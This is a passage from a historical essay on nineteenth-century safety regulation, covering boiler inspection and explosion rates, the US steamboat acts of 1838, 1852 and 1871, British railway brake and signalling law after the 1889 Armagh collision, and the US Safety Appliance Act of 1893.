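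Fressoz also gives annual figures per 10,000 boilers for four countries between 1882 and 1892:

| Per 10,000 boilers a year | Germany | United Kingdom | France | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explosions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Deaths | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 29 |

The British explosion figure in the table looks too high. Bartrip reproduces counts by the insurance historian W. H. Chaloner that average 39 explosions and 31 deaths a year from 1882 to 1885. Using insurers' estimate of 120,000 boilers in the 1880s, that is 2.6 deaths per 10,000 boilers, close to the table's figure, but only a little over three explosions per 10,000. The table probably includes small bursts that Chaloner left out, since the 1882 Act defined a boiler broadly. Deaths are harder to miss or exclude by definition, and the British death rate per boiler was about half the French rate.

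Some of that difference may come from where people used their boilers. French farmers threshed grain with portable steam engines, which were less supervised and less safe than factory boilers. American boilers, many of them cheap machines in remote sawmills, did far worse than either. Germany did best, but Fressoz does not describe its rules or inspectors in enough detail to say why.

The French figures are also a rough test of the thickness rule. France abolished the rule in 1865, and the country's explosion rate was lower in the 1880s than in the 1860s, so there is no sign that abolition caused a wave of explosions. The rule may still have prevented accidents while it was in force. Old boilers with thick plates stayed in use for years after 1865, and inspection by associations was spreading, and both could have kept explosions down after the rule ended.

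Fressoz credits British insurers' inspections with bringing down the national explosion rate from the 1870s. Bartrip accepts that inspected boilers had a good record but concludes that private inspection was "never effective in controlling explosions", because it was voluntary. Hiller estimated in 1870 that fewer than 20,000 boilers had independent inspection, less than a fifth of even the lowest total given to the committee. By the 1880s about half of British boilers had insurance, so Fressoz's account fits that decade better.

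Comparing insured with uninsured boilers also exaggerates the effect of inspection. One witness told the committee of 1870 that the firms paying for inspection were those that looked after their boilers anyway. Insurers widened the difference by turning away bad boilers, which then counted as uninsured if they exploded.

A calculation helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose that a fifth of boilers were insured in the 1860s and exploded at a rate of two per 10,000, while the rate for all boilers was six. The uninsured ones would have exploded at a rate of seven. If inspection caused the whole difference, insuring half of all boilers would have cut the national rate to about 4.5. If the difference arose only because careful owners bought insurance first, the national rate would have stayed at six. It fell to between three and five, which suggests that inspection prevented some explosions.

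But other improvements could have produced the same fall. Bartrip lists stronger end plates, machine riveting and mild steel, all of which spread between the 1850s and the 1870s, as well as better-trained workers and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880. Better medical care may have reduced deaths, though not explosions. The business cycle mattered too, because owners pushed their boilers harder and put off repairs when trade was good. Insurers' engineers probably also helped spread some of the technical improvements, so it isn't possible to say how much of the fall each cause produced.

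French law had required every high-pressure boiler to be inspected, but only briefly and from the outside. British insurers in the 1860s inspected thoroughly, but most owners did not use them. Bartrip thinks the Manchester association almost certainly delayed government inspection by offering an alternative. If every British boiler had been as safe as the insured ones, roughly 470 of the 710 people killed in the 1860s would have survived. Compulsory inspection would have saved fewer, because it could not have made every owner as careful as those who had volunteered.

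## Three United States steamboat laws: 1838, 1852 and 1871

British boiler owners could pay an insurer to inspect their boilers. But by 1842 American underwriters had stopped covering steamboat losses caused by boiler explosions, according to Mashaw (2008), a history of early federal administration. The United States relied on government inspection, under a law that Congress passed in 1838 and rewrote twice. The 1838 law required inspectors to certify sound boilers but did not define "sound". The 1852 law listed materials, tests and devices in detail, and one of the devices caused years of trouble. The 1871 law mainly reorganised enforcement.

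### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In the three decades after 1816, 185 steamboats exploded on western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, by Invention & Technology's count. The Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia craftsmen and scientists, offered a silver medal in 1827 for a way to make boilers safer, but nobody won it. In 1830 it appointed a committee on explosions, which could not afford experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham was investigating the same problem for Congress after about sixty people died on the Helen McGregor at Memphis. He read about the committee in a newspaper and offered it what became the first federal grant for private research. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, asked for about $1,500.

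The team built a glass boiler with brass ends, 14 inches long, to compare the gauge readings with the real water level. They also built an iron boiler three feet long, set in a brick furnace. They used the two boilers to test the main theories of the time.

When the team injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. Many engineers had believed that if the water ran low and the metal overheated, fresh water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. In the quarry tests, the team raised the pressure slowly and the boiler still exploded, although western boatmen thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. These results mattered for regulation because an inspector can look for weak metal and excessive pressure but can do little about an unexplained surge in pressure.

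The team also tested the fusible (easily melted) alloys that French law required for melting plates. Steam pressure squeezed some ingredients out of the alloy, making it unreliable. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube, which would expose it to the heat but not the pressure. A second group under the chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to measure the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures.

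The Franklin Institute published the first part of its results in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. The Institute recommended a system of inspection and certification, minimum standards for safety devices, operating procedures and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

### The Act of 1838

Congress showed little interest at first. Daniel Webster reported that one member wanted the government to "attend to its own business". The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House would not. On 25 April, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at once near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, though some estimates are higher. The House then agreed to legislate, and the Act became law on 7 July.

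Under the Act, an owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, and paid the inspector five dollars to examine the hull and five to examine the boilers. The inspector certified that the boilers were fit for use, but the Act did not define fitness or require a pressure test. Langlois and colleagues point out that without such a test, even a careful inspection by eye was almost useless. Owners also had to employ "competent" engineers, but the Act did not define competence either.

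In December 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported to the Senate on what had gone wrong with the 1838 Act. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and did not know the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain could pick an inspector who knew least about whichever part of the boat was in the worst condition. Boats passed through many districts, so captains could look for the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for fees. The Act also made officers liable for manslaughter if their negligence killed someone, but prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

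Two of the Act's few specific technical rules were mistakes. The Act required iron rods or chains instead of rope to connect the wheel to the rudder, because rope could burn. The iron made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. The Act also required engineers to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. Burke's informants thought opening it by hand could sometimes set off an explosion. Opening the valve would also have let water boil away at the dock, where the feed pumps on most boats did not run.

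Congress had better proposals available. In 1832 a House committee drafted a bill that would have required engineers to keep the pump going at stops, and inspectors to test every boiler four times a year at three times its permitted pressure. The committee doubted that Congress knew enough to prescribe how to build a steamboat, and did not press the bill. By 1838 the Institute's report had provided much of that knowledge.

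The historian John Burke argued in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) that Americans first had to overcome the belief that government should not interfere with private business. Mashaw checked the documents and found little sign that members of Congress thought regulation unconstitutional. But members who accepted that Congress had the power to regulate could still dislike using it. According to Langlois and colleagues, many Democrats preferred to punish owners after an accident. Much of the 1838 Act took this approach. That preference probably explains the Act's approach better than haste does, because the Senate had passed its bill three months before the Moselle exploded.

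### The Act of 1852

The second Act had 43 sections, compared with 13 in the first. Congress passed it on 30 August 1852, a month after at least seventy people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay on the Hudson. A Senate committee had recommended many of the technical provisions in 1840, and Congress had been consulting western engineers since 1850. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, nevertheless says that Congress acted in great haste.

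| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors | Chosen by judges, paid by the owner | Salaried, under nine supervising inspectors | Salaried, under a single national head |
| Boilers | "Fit for use" | Stamped iron plate, annual pressure test, pressure limit | Updated specifications |
| Crew | Owner to hire competent engineers | Licences for engineers and pilots | Licences for masters and chief mates too |
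| Detailed rules | Nobody had power to make them | Board of supervising inspectors | Central service with wider powers |

The most useful requirement was probably the hydrostatic test, a water-pressure test like France's but at one and a half times the working pressure instead of three. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits without exploding. The Act also capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. At that pressure the shell of a typical Mississippi boiler was under a stress of 9,240 pounds per square inch, and the test raised this to about 13,900.

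Some boats may have ignored the pressure limit. Bernhardt (2008) writes in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* that pressures in western engines exceeded 200 pounds by the mid-1850s.

Parts of the 1852 Act were as vague as the 1838 Act. A hull had to be "suitable for the service", and inspectors licensed engineers whose character, habits and knowledge satisfied them. Inspectors could also waive the statute's boiler rules if following them would be unjust and ignoring them would be safe. But a supervising inspector now heard appeals, and the nine supervising inspectors met as a board to make common rules. The board first met in October 1852, before the Act took effect, and quickly set the minimum floor space for each passenger. It later told local inspectors to require spark arresters on boats that burned wood and a notice in every stateroom showing where to find the life preservers.

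The board also made rules for pilots. In March 1853 the Cincinnati inspectors suspended the licences of pilots whose boats had collided in fog, for not sounding their bells and whistles at least every two minutes. The suspensions were short because the rule was new.

*Boiler Wrecks* blames the failure of the 1838 Act largely on Congress's decision to leave the details of inspection for later, and compares the Act with California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But the Act of 1852 also left many details for later, and it worked much better. The problem in 1838 was that Congress left the details to hundreds of separate inspections, and nobody could turn one inspector's judgement into a rule for the others.

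### Fusible alloy and the Evans safety guard

The 1852 Act also required fusible alloy in boilers. This rule had more science behind it than most, since Bache had studied the alloys closely. Soon after the Act took effect, the board banned boilers in which the alloy touched steam under pressure, because of the weakness Bache had found.

The inventor Cadwallader Evans, with Bache's guidance, had developed a device that seemed to solve the problem. The Evans safety guard contained an alloy that melted when the boiler got dangerously hot, setting off an alarm. The Act did not name the guard, but the Treasury treated the alloy requirement as a reason to promote it, and by 1855 hundreds of boats had one. Some experienced boatmen were enthusiastic. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who had watched the Knoxville blow up beside his own boat at New Orleans, said he would happily stand over boilers fitted with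 the guard and defy anyone to burst them.

Most engineers hated the guards, calling them "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They said the alloy was defective and resented losing control of their machinery. Treasury officials distrusted the engineers and wanted a device that would work even if the engineer was careless. The officials paid chemists to improve the alloy, and in 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer for interfering with a guard. By the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly given up on the guards. Bernhardt concludes that the guards apparently did not work well.

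Mashaw describes the board more favourably, as an independent body that preferred performance rules and avoided giving any inventor a monopoly. Mashaw used the board's published proceedings, which Bernhardt considers sanitised, while Bernhardt read more than 800 pages of Treasury correspondence. Both accounts could be right, since the board could dislike design rules in general and still have to enforce the one Congress had written into the statute.

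The board could not amend the Act itself, so in 1856 it drafted a bill of 28 sections and lobbied for it in Washington. In its annual reports up to 1860, the board complained that Congress had done nothing. Among other changes, it wanted the law to cover ferries, tugs and freight boats, which were still subject only to the Act of 1838. The board thought that these exempt boats, whose pilots did not have to follow its rules, might be causing collisions with passenger steamers.

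The pressure test and the alloy rule were both precise, but the alloy rule became outdated much faster. An inspector can apply a pressure test to a boiler of any design. The alloy rule required every passenger boat to use one method of detecting overheating, and it became a burden when that method proved unreliable.

### Did the laws reduce explosions?

David Denault, one of Langlois's co-authors, compiled figures for explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. The table averages them for the years before the first Act, between the first two Acts, and after the second. It omits 1838 because the first Act came partway through that year. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

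| Average | 1831–37 | 1839–52 | 1853–60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person-miles a year | 0.34 billion | 1.2 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Explosions a year | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Deaths a year | 65 | 111 | 72 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 20 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 189 | 92 | 28 |

The yearly death totals are misleading because traffic grew so quickly. More people died each year after 1838 than before, but a passenger's risk per mile halved.

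The paper found that the Act of 1838 had no significant effect, since travel had already been getting safer. This fits what Burke's informants said about the inspections, but the annual figures leave some room for doubt. There were about 38 explosions per billion person-miles in the late 1820s, between 20 and 26 in every year from 1833 to 1838, and between 5 and 15 in every year from 1839 to 1852. Something seems to have made travel safer around 1838, possibly the Act's penalties, the shock of the Moselle explosion, the Institute's reports or better machinery.

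There is stronger evidence that the Act of 1852 worked. Langlois and colleagues projected explosion rates as if the earlier trend had continued. Multiplying those rates by the traffic gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice as high by 1860. If the projection is right, the law made boats safer much sooner, but ordinary improvements would have achieved a good part of the reduction within a decade.

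Those improvements also make the law's effect hard to isolate. In the few years before 1852, many boats acquired the "doctor", a separate pump that could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. Glass water gauges became practical at about the same time. In 1849, 10,000 copies of Burke's report were published, with long extracts from the Institute's study. A test for an earlier break found no significant change in 1848 or 1850. This is evidence against the idea that the new equipment explains the whole change, although owners may have been fitting it over several years.

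The exemptions probably make the Act look less effective than it was. Denault took the explosion data from general lists of steamboats, so the data presumably include boats that the Act did not cover.

Historians have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. *Gently Down the Stream (2002)*, a Harvard student paper, credits the two Acts together with a dramatic fall in explosions. Bernhardt cites Denault's 1993 thesis for the view that nobody can show that the inspection service reduced the accident rate. But in 1994, Denault and his co-authors found a significant effect for the 1852 Act. They also suggested that federal research on boilers may have saved more lives than regulation. This is possible, but they did not include research in their statistical model, so they could not compare its effect with that of regulation.

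In 1853 the board reported that explosions had fallen to a fifth of their earlier rate and deaths had fallen by 75 per cent, but it declined to say whether the law or luck was responsible. Luck clearly helped, since Denault's figures imply ten deaths on the western rivers in 1853 and 114 the following year.

### The Sultana and the Act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning home from Confederate prison camps. Probably more than 1,700 died, almost three times the number killed in all boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1853 and 1860.

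The law already prohibited much of what went wrong. The boat was carrying far more people than it was built for, and since 1852 the law had required inspectors to certify how many passengers a steamer could take. One of its boilers was also damaged. The boilermaker who last worked on the boiler wanted to make a more extensive repair and at first refused to just patch it, but he gave in under pressure from the crew. The 1852 Act required licensed engineers to report known defects at the earliest opportunity. According to *Boiler Wrecks*, corruption in the contracts for carrying the soldiers encouraged overloading, and officials ignored warnings.

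In the Act of 1871, Congress concentrated on enforcement. Stricter construction standards would not have fixed the problem. The act gave the inspection service central leadership and set uniform qualifications for inspectors. It also extended licensing to masters and chief mates, so a captain could now lose his livelihood, as an engineer already could, and it confirmed the inspectors' power to limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard eventually took over the service's duties.

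It is less clear that the new system would have saved the Sultana. A national head could discipline a lax local inspector, but an inspector who visited once a year would not have been there when the crew decided to patch the boiler or when the soldiers came aboard. Denault's series ends in 1860, so it cannot show whether the 1871 Act made steamboats safer.

### Leveson's comparison with software

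Leveson first presented the comparison between steam engines and software at an engineering conference in 1992. The blog post *Steam coming out of your subroutines?* quotes Leveson as writing that "we can learn from the past before we repeat the same mistakes".

Leveson argued that early safety devices disappointed because inventors did not understand why boilers exploded. The patent records support this. Inventors had patented more than 400 devices by 1848, and Burke's survey found none that could be relied on to prevent explosions. But the Evans guard shows that scientific knowledge was not enough. It came out of the best boiler research in the country, yet it failed on the boats, where the engineers did not trust it. The doctor pump, which was more successful, came from builders gradually improving their engines.

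Leveson also argued that early steam engineers lacked proper training. Some western engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months, and Haldeman thought barely one in twenty could do the calculations for a safety valve. Owners often preferred poorly trained engineers because they were cheaper. But better training would not have fixed the feed pumps that stopped whenever the boat did. Licensing and pressure tests both began in 1853, so the accident figures cannot show which saved more lives.

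## Railway accident inquiries first, compulsory brakes and couplers later

Unlike the steamboat inspectors, to whom Congress gave a list of equipment to enforce, the railway inspectors the British Parliament created in 1840 had almost nothing to enforce on lines already in use. For almost fifty years they investigated accidents, published their findings and urged companies to buy better equipment, until Parliament let the Board of Trade order brakes and signalling in 1889. The United States followed a similar course before passing its 1893 law on brakes and couplers. Both laws were well drafted, partly because legislators knew so much by then, but many passengers and railway workers died in the meantime.

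### Inspectors who could not give orders

One of the first accidents the British inspectors investigated happened at Howden in Yorkshire on 7 August 1840, three days before the Act became law. A large iron casting fell off a wagon, derailed the carriage behind it and killed five passengers. Sir Frederick Smith, the first head of the inspectorate, found that the railway's staff had not tied the casting down properly.

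The inspectors' only real power was over new lines. From 1842, the Board could postpone a new line's opening, and the inspectors gradually built up a list of requirements for new lines. But a line already open could keep its old equipment and methods. The railway from Newry to Armagh in the north of Ireland opened in 1864, before the inspectors required block signalling on new lines, and it still had none in 1889.

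The Act of 1840 let inspectors examine a railway but gave them no explicit power to hold an inquiry after an accident, so they relied on the companies to cooperate. The Regulation of Railways Act 1871 let inspectors summon railway staff and demand documents. It also required companies to report collisions and derailments of passenger trains even when nobody was hurt, and required the Board of Trade to publish the inspectors' reports.

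By then the inspectors were repeatedly recommending interlocked points and signals, continuous brakes, and block signalling, which keeps trains apart by distance instead of time.

### Making companies publish their own failings

MPs and peers used the accident reports to ask for more information. According to Hansard, Lord Buckhurst asked for figures on block signalling in May 1872 and told the Lords that the latest reports often mentioned it as a safeguard. In 1873 Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson brought a motion in the Commons for wider use of all three remedies (Hansard, *Railway Accidents Resolution*). The same year, Parliament required companies to submit official reports on their signalling.

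The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, in the Irish Statute Book, included a form covering the places where another line or a siding met a passenger line. Each company had to report how many of these places met the inspectors' "usual requirements" on interlocking and how many did not. On a second form, it had to report how much of its railway it worked by telegraph. The inspectors' requirements had no legal force on older lines, but companies now had to report officially how often they fell short of them.

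Signalling seems to have improved more than braking. Arthur Peel, an MP, told the Commons in 1879 that accidents caused by defective points and signals had fallen a great deal in six years, while those caused by inadequate brakes had risen. This fits the idea that the returns worked, because Parliament had required them for signalling since 1873 but for brakes only since 1878. But companies had their own reasons to improve signalling on busy lines, so the returns may not explain all of the improvement.

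The Board had been asking for better brakes since 1858, when it told companies in a circular that most trains had too little brake power. In 1877 a royal commission recommended legally requiring companies to provide enough brake power to stop any train within 500 yards. That August the Board sent another circular listing conditions for a good brake. One was that the brake be automatic, meaning that it applied itself if the train broke apart. The Act of 1878 then made companies report every six months on the brakes they used.

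The MP William Baxter argued in the same 1879 debate that persuasion had failed. According to Hansard, officials had inquired into 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876 and thought better brakes would have prevented or lessened 952 of them. The London and North Western, which carried about a tenth of the country's passengers, had fitted 600 brakes since the Board's circulars, and none met the conditions. The company's chairman did not believe that "any man in his senses" would risk trains with an automatic brake. He had some reason to worry, since a brake that applies itself when a pipe breaks may also stop a train in an awkward place when a pipe leaks.

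Colonel Makins, who was connected with another railway company, gave the best case for waiting. Four or five brakes were said to meet the Board's conditions, but all of them sometimes failed, including the air brake of the American inventor George Westinghouse. An automatic brake cost about £60 for an engine and £27 to £30 for each carriage, before fitting. Makins put the company's total at £75,000 to £80,000 and did not want it to pay twice. The company had ordered automatic brakes but could not get them delivered, and he expected the patent holders to double their prices if Parliament made brakes compulsory. He also wanted the Board to indicate more closely which brake it preferred, though that would have made the price problem worse.

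Baxter had already answered some of this. He argued that the companies were wasting money, because they would have to replace most of the brakes they were fitting. The Midland was using six kinds, and the Caledonian had experimented for eight years without result. Baxter had also heard that some companies had stopped fitting brakes because they expected a law soon. If so, the government had slowed adoption by threatening a rule without setting a date for it.

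Peel put the rate of adoption at 3 per cent of engines and 4 per cent of carriages in the latest half-year. At that rate, fitting every carriage would have taken more than twelve years, starting with none fitted. About three-quarters of American passenger vehicles already had continuous brakes, according to Baxter.

Ten years later the results were very uneven. Hansard for June 1889 records that Sir Michael Hicks Beach, President of the Board of Trade, broadly confirmed figures that the MP Francis Channing had put to the Commons. In England, 18 per cent of vehicles had no continuous brake and 22 per cent had one that did not meet the conditions, leaving 60 per cent that complied. In Scotland, 40 per cent had no continuous brake. On the four main Irish railways, only one engine and six vehicles had an automatic brake.

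### Armagh, 12 June 1889

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland had none of those six vehicles. It used the simple vacuum brake, which the driver applied by drawing air out of a pipe running along the train. If the pipe came apart, the brake stopped working. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so a broken pipe applies them.

On 12 June 1889 the company ran a Sunday school excursion from Armagh with about 940 passengers in 15 vehicles. The engine stalled just short of the top of a long hill. The company's chief clerk, who was in charge, decided to save time by taking the front five vehicles on to the next station and coming back for the rest. Once the crew disconnected the brake pipe, only a hand brake in the last vehicle and some stones under the wheels held the other ten on the slope.

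As the driver tried to start, the front part of the train rolled back slightly and bumped the rear part, which began to run downhill. It travelled about a mile and a half and hit the next passenger train, which had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the excursion. The company kept trains apart by time, so nobody at the station could tell that the line was still occupied.

Major-General Hutchinson, who inspected the Armagh rail accident of 12 June 1889, reported on 8 July that 78 passengers had died and 260 had been injured (transcribed in Sinton Family Trees, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, 2002). ORR, the present railway regulator, puts the final number of deaths at 80. Hutchinson took a similar train up the same hill and found that the hand brake could hold ten vehicles by itself, even when bumped. He concluded that either the guard had not applied it fully or a passenger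 had meddled with it, and he held the chief clerk most responsible. But he also found that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision, whatever the crew did.

In 1878 Hutchinson had investigated another collision on the company's lines between two parts of a divided train, and had told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented that one too. The company answered that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake, but it was still using that brake eleven years later. It also worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system, according to a question in Hansard.

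### The Act of 1889

Six days after the collision, Hicks Beach told the Commons that he would try to legislate that session if Hutchinson's report showed that a law could have helped. The Act passed on 30 August, eleven weeks and two days after the accident. Parliament could move this fast because the Board already knew what to require. Hicks Beach supported the Bill with collisions from the previous year's accident reports, linking each to the lack of block signalling, interlocking or a proper brake. The brake conditions came largely from the circular of 1877.

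The Act let the Board order a company to adopt the three systems by a set date, rather than making them compulsory itself. The Board had to hear the company first and could allow exceptions, according to the text in the Irish Statute Book. A poor company could borrow the money on terms that put the new lenders level with or ahead of its existing ones. Orders took time, and in August 1890, according to Hansard, the Board had still not made one for the company whose train had crashed at Armagh, although the company had promised to fit the brakes.

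MPs disagreed about how specific the law should be. According to Hansard, John Brunner thought passengers would be safer if railway managers chose the equipment, and did not want officials deciding "the precise form of appliances". Molloy thought the brake clause was too narrow and wanted the Board's powers to cover future inventions. In the Lords, Hansard reports, Lord Balfour said that the Board would not prescribe any brake by name and would accept any that met five conditions, including that it be durable and in regular daily use. Daily use presumably meant that crews would know how the brake behaved and would discover faults at an ordinary station stop instead of in an emergency.

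Serious accidents caused by poor brakes largely ended in Britain once the companies had complied. The approach had one lasting drawback, which Baxter had foreseen. Some companies met the conditions with the vacuum brake and others with the Westinghouse air brake. The two systems do not work together, so carriages that ran over several companies' lines often had to carry both.

Hicks Beach had also wanted powers over the couplings between wagons, because shunters were often crushed while joining them. He dropped those clauses in July after "very large and persistent opposition", as Hansard records. One MP blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. Collieries and merchants had kept these wagons from the days when anyone could run wagons on a railway, and they would have had to pay for new couplings.

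The UK Parliament still used the older method of requiring reports for working hours. The Bill required companies to report staff who worked more than twelve hours at a time, and one MP wanted to limit the day to eight. The Act as passed let the Board choose the number of hours that triggered a report, but did not let it order anyone to work less.

### From Massachusetts to Congress

Massachusetts set up a board of railroad commissioners in 1869 that could investigate and recommend but had little power to give orders. One of its members, Charles Francis Adams Jr., relied on publicity. In August 1871 an express ran into the back of a stopped local train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 people. The Eastern Railroad was not using the telegraph to track its trains. The commissioners called the state's railway managers together and pressed them to use the telegraph and fit better brakes.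 Many companies put air brakes on their passenger trains, though no law required it.

Freight trains were harder to equip. A railway could fit brakes to its own passenger trains and benefit at once, but freight cars travelled all over the country on other companies' lines. A company that paid for new brakes or couplers on its freight cars gained little until other railways did the same.

The usual freight coupler was the link and pin. As the cars came together, a worker stood between them, guided an iron link into a socket with one hand, then dropped a pin through it with the other. A worker who did not pull the first hand away in time could lose it. Americans called the device the "man killer", according to a 1920s study by the International Labour Office, *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*. Brakemen also rode on the cars to work the hand brakes. *History of Workplace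 Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* explains that American railways carried mostly freight, which was much more dangerous to workers than passenger traffic.

The Master Car Builders, an association of railway engineers, worked on both problems. In 1886 it tested brakes on trains of about fifty freight cars at Burlington, Iowa. The air brakes that worked well on short passenger trains did badly. The drop in air pressure that applied the brakes took so long to travel along the pipe that the front cars slowed first and the rear cars slammed into them. The association held more trials in 1887, and later that year Westinghouse produced a faster valve that largely solved the problem.

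Also in 1887, the association chose a standard coupler based on a design by Eli Janney. Each car had a hinged iron jaw, and the two jaws locked together when the cars met. Inventors had already produced many automatic couplers, but different kinds often would not connect with each other.

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission the same year, mainly to deal with railway rates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls it the first modern federal regulatory agency, although the steamboat inspectors had been making rules since 1852. The railway unions strongly supported safety laws, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993).

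### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

President Benjamin Harrison signed the Act on 2 March 1893. In U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, the main requirements are short:

- From 1 January 1898, cars in interstate traffic had to have couplers "coupling automatically by impact" that workers could undo without going between the cars.
- From the same date, enough cars in each train had to have power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using hand brakes.
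- From July 1895, every car had to have secure handholds.

The coupler requirement was a performance rule and did not name Janney's design. On its own, it would have allowed two companies to fit automatic couplers that did not connect. The industry's 1887 standard addressed this problem. Congress also relied on the industry to set the couplers' height, giving the American Railway Association ninety days to choose a standard and telling the Interstate Commerce Commission to choose one if the association did not. A railway that had fitted enough power brakes could refuse cars without them, which gave neighbouring railways a reason to fit them too before the deadline.

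The penalty was $100 for each violation. A worker hurt by a car that didn't meet the law's requirements could still sue, even if he had known about the defect and stayed in the job.

The Act let the Commission extend the deadline for any company that showed good cause. According to the International Labour Office, automatic couplers became compulsory on most lines on 1 January 1900, two years late, and on the rest in September 1903. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) treats the five-year wait and its extension as signs of the industry's power. That may be right, but refitting the country's freight cars was also a very large job. European main lines still did not generally use automatic couplers in the 1920s, so the article is wrong to say that European countries had already required them.

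### Did the couplers save lives?

The table uses the International Labour Office's figures, with two numbers for 1902 that it seems to have swapped put back in place.

| | 1893 | 1902 | 1907 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers killed or injured in coupling and uncoupling | 11,710 | 2,276 | 4,244 |
| Killed per 1,000 train crew | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Injured per 1,000 train crew | 62.8 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
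| Coupling deaths per 1,000 railway employees | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Deaths from all other causes per 1,000 railway employees | 2.62 | 2.38 | 2.53 |

The study labels the second and third rows as rates per thousand coupling operations. That label can't be right, because it would mean the whole country coupled cars only about 500 times a day in 1893. The figures make sense as rates per thousand engine and train crew, of whom there were about 180,000.

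Coupling killed or injured about one crew member in fifteen in 1893 and one in a hundred by 1902. The best evidence that the couplers were responsible is that coupling deaths fell by 76 per cent while deaths from other causes fell by only 9 per cent. If railways had simply become safer or reporting had become laxer, deaths from other causes should have fallen sharply too.

The increase after 1902 is harder to explain. The International Labour Office attributes it to growth in traffic and employment, but the rates per worker also rose, though they were still far below the 1893 level.

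British railways had a lower rate of coupling deaths than American railways, even without automatic couplers. From 1911 to 1914, coupling killed 0.02 workers per thousand employees a year in the United Kingdom, compared with an average of 0.14 in the United States from 1905 to 1914. The true gap was probably wider, since American railways counted a death only if it happened within 24 hours of the accident. In 1908 Colonel Yorke, a British inspector, gave much of the credit to the shunting pole, a long pole that let workers couple goods wagons from the side. He also mentioned better lighting and discipline.

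The coupling clauses that Hicks Beach dropped in 1889 therefore look less important now than they did to the railway unions. Around 1900 some of the Board's permanent staff wanted to make automatic couplers compulsory, but its inspectors thought the companies' safety rules were enough. A cheap pole did much of the job for which the Americans had needed to fit new equipment to every car, but shunters were still dying during the years it took to spread.

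### The price of waiting

Britain's delay in making better brakes compulsory after 1877 is hard to defend. Baxter counted 851 passengers and railway staff killed or injured in train accidents in 1877, an unusually safe year, and 1,074 in 1878. If brakes were relevant to 77 per cent of these casualties, the same share as in the accidents investigated earlier, better ones might have helped 650 to 830 people a year. That is an upper limit, because many of the accidents would still have happened, though less severely, and companies were fitting more good brakes each year. Even a fifth of that number would be more than a hundred people a year.

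The Board learned little in those twelve years that changed its requirements. Brakes became more reliable and easier to buy, which answered some of Makins's objections. But a law passed in 1878 could have set generous deadlines to allow for those improvements, so Parliament probably waited about ten years too long.

A law passed around 1870 would have been much riskier. Westinghouse's first air brake used compressed air from the engine to push the brakes on, so it failed if the pipe broke, just as the brake at Armagh did. The automatic version came a few years later. If Parliament had required the best brake available in 1870, it could have made that weakness compulsory. A performance rule would not necessarily have avoided the problem, because a simple vacuum brake works as long as the train stays in one piece and might well have passed the royal commission's 500-yard test. The Board knew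 to ask for more than a short stopping distance because its inspectors had studied accidents in which trains separated.

American freight railways had better reasons to wait until 1887, because before then there was neither a suitable brake for long trains nor a common coupler. A law requiring automatic couplers in the 1870s might have led railways to install incompatible types, leaving workers to go between the cars and join them by hand.

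The industry chose a coupler in 1887, but the Act came only in 1893, and each year of delay led to many deaths and injuries. If the crews of 1893 had faced the coupling risks of 1902, about 320 fewer of them would have died that year and about 9,600 fewer would have been injured. Congress could not have prevented all of these casualties by acting in 1887, since the railways would still have needed years to refit their cars. But if an earlier law would have brought the whole conversion forward by six years, it would probably have saved well over a thousand lives.

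## Liability for damage by engines

From the earliest days of steam railways, sparks and hot cinders from locomotive chimneys started fires, including in farmers' crops beside the line. British courts decided who should pay by reading the Acts that had authorised the railways, although most of those Acts did not mention fires. As a result, a careful railway company usually paid nothing, while the owner of a traction engine had to pay for the same kind of damage.

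### How permission to use engines became a defence

The first important case was R v Pease (1832). Part of the Stockton and Darlington line ran beside a turnpike, where the locomotives startled horses, which overturned carriages and bolted with their riders. Prosecutors charged the company's directors and enginemen with public nuisance, but the court found for the railway. According to *Railway Sparks* (Wilde, 2019), the judge reasoned that a railway can't operate without causing some harm, so Parliament must have accepted that harm when it authorised the line. He also assumed that Parliament had weighed the harm against the public benefit.

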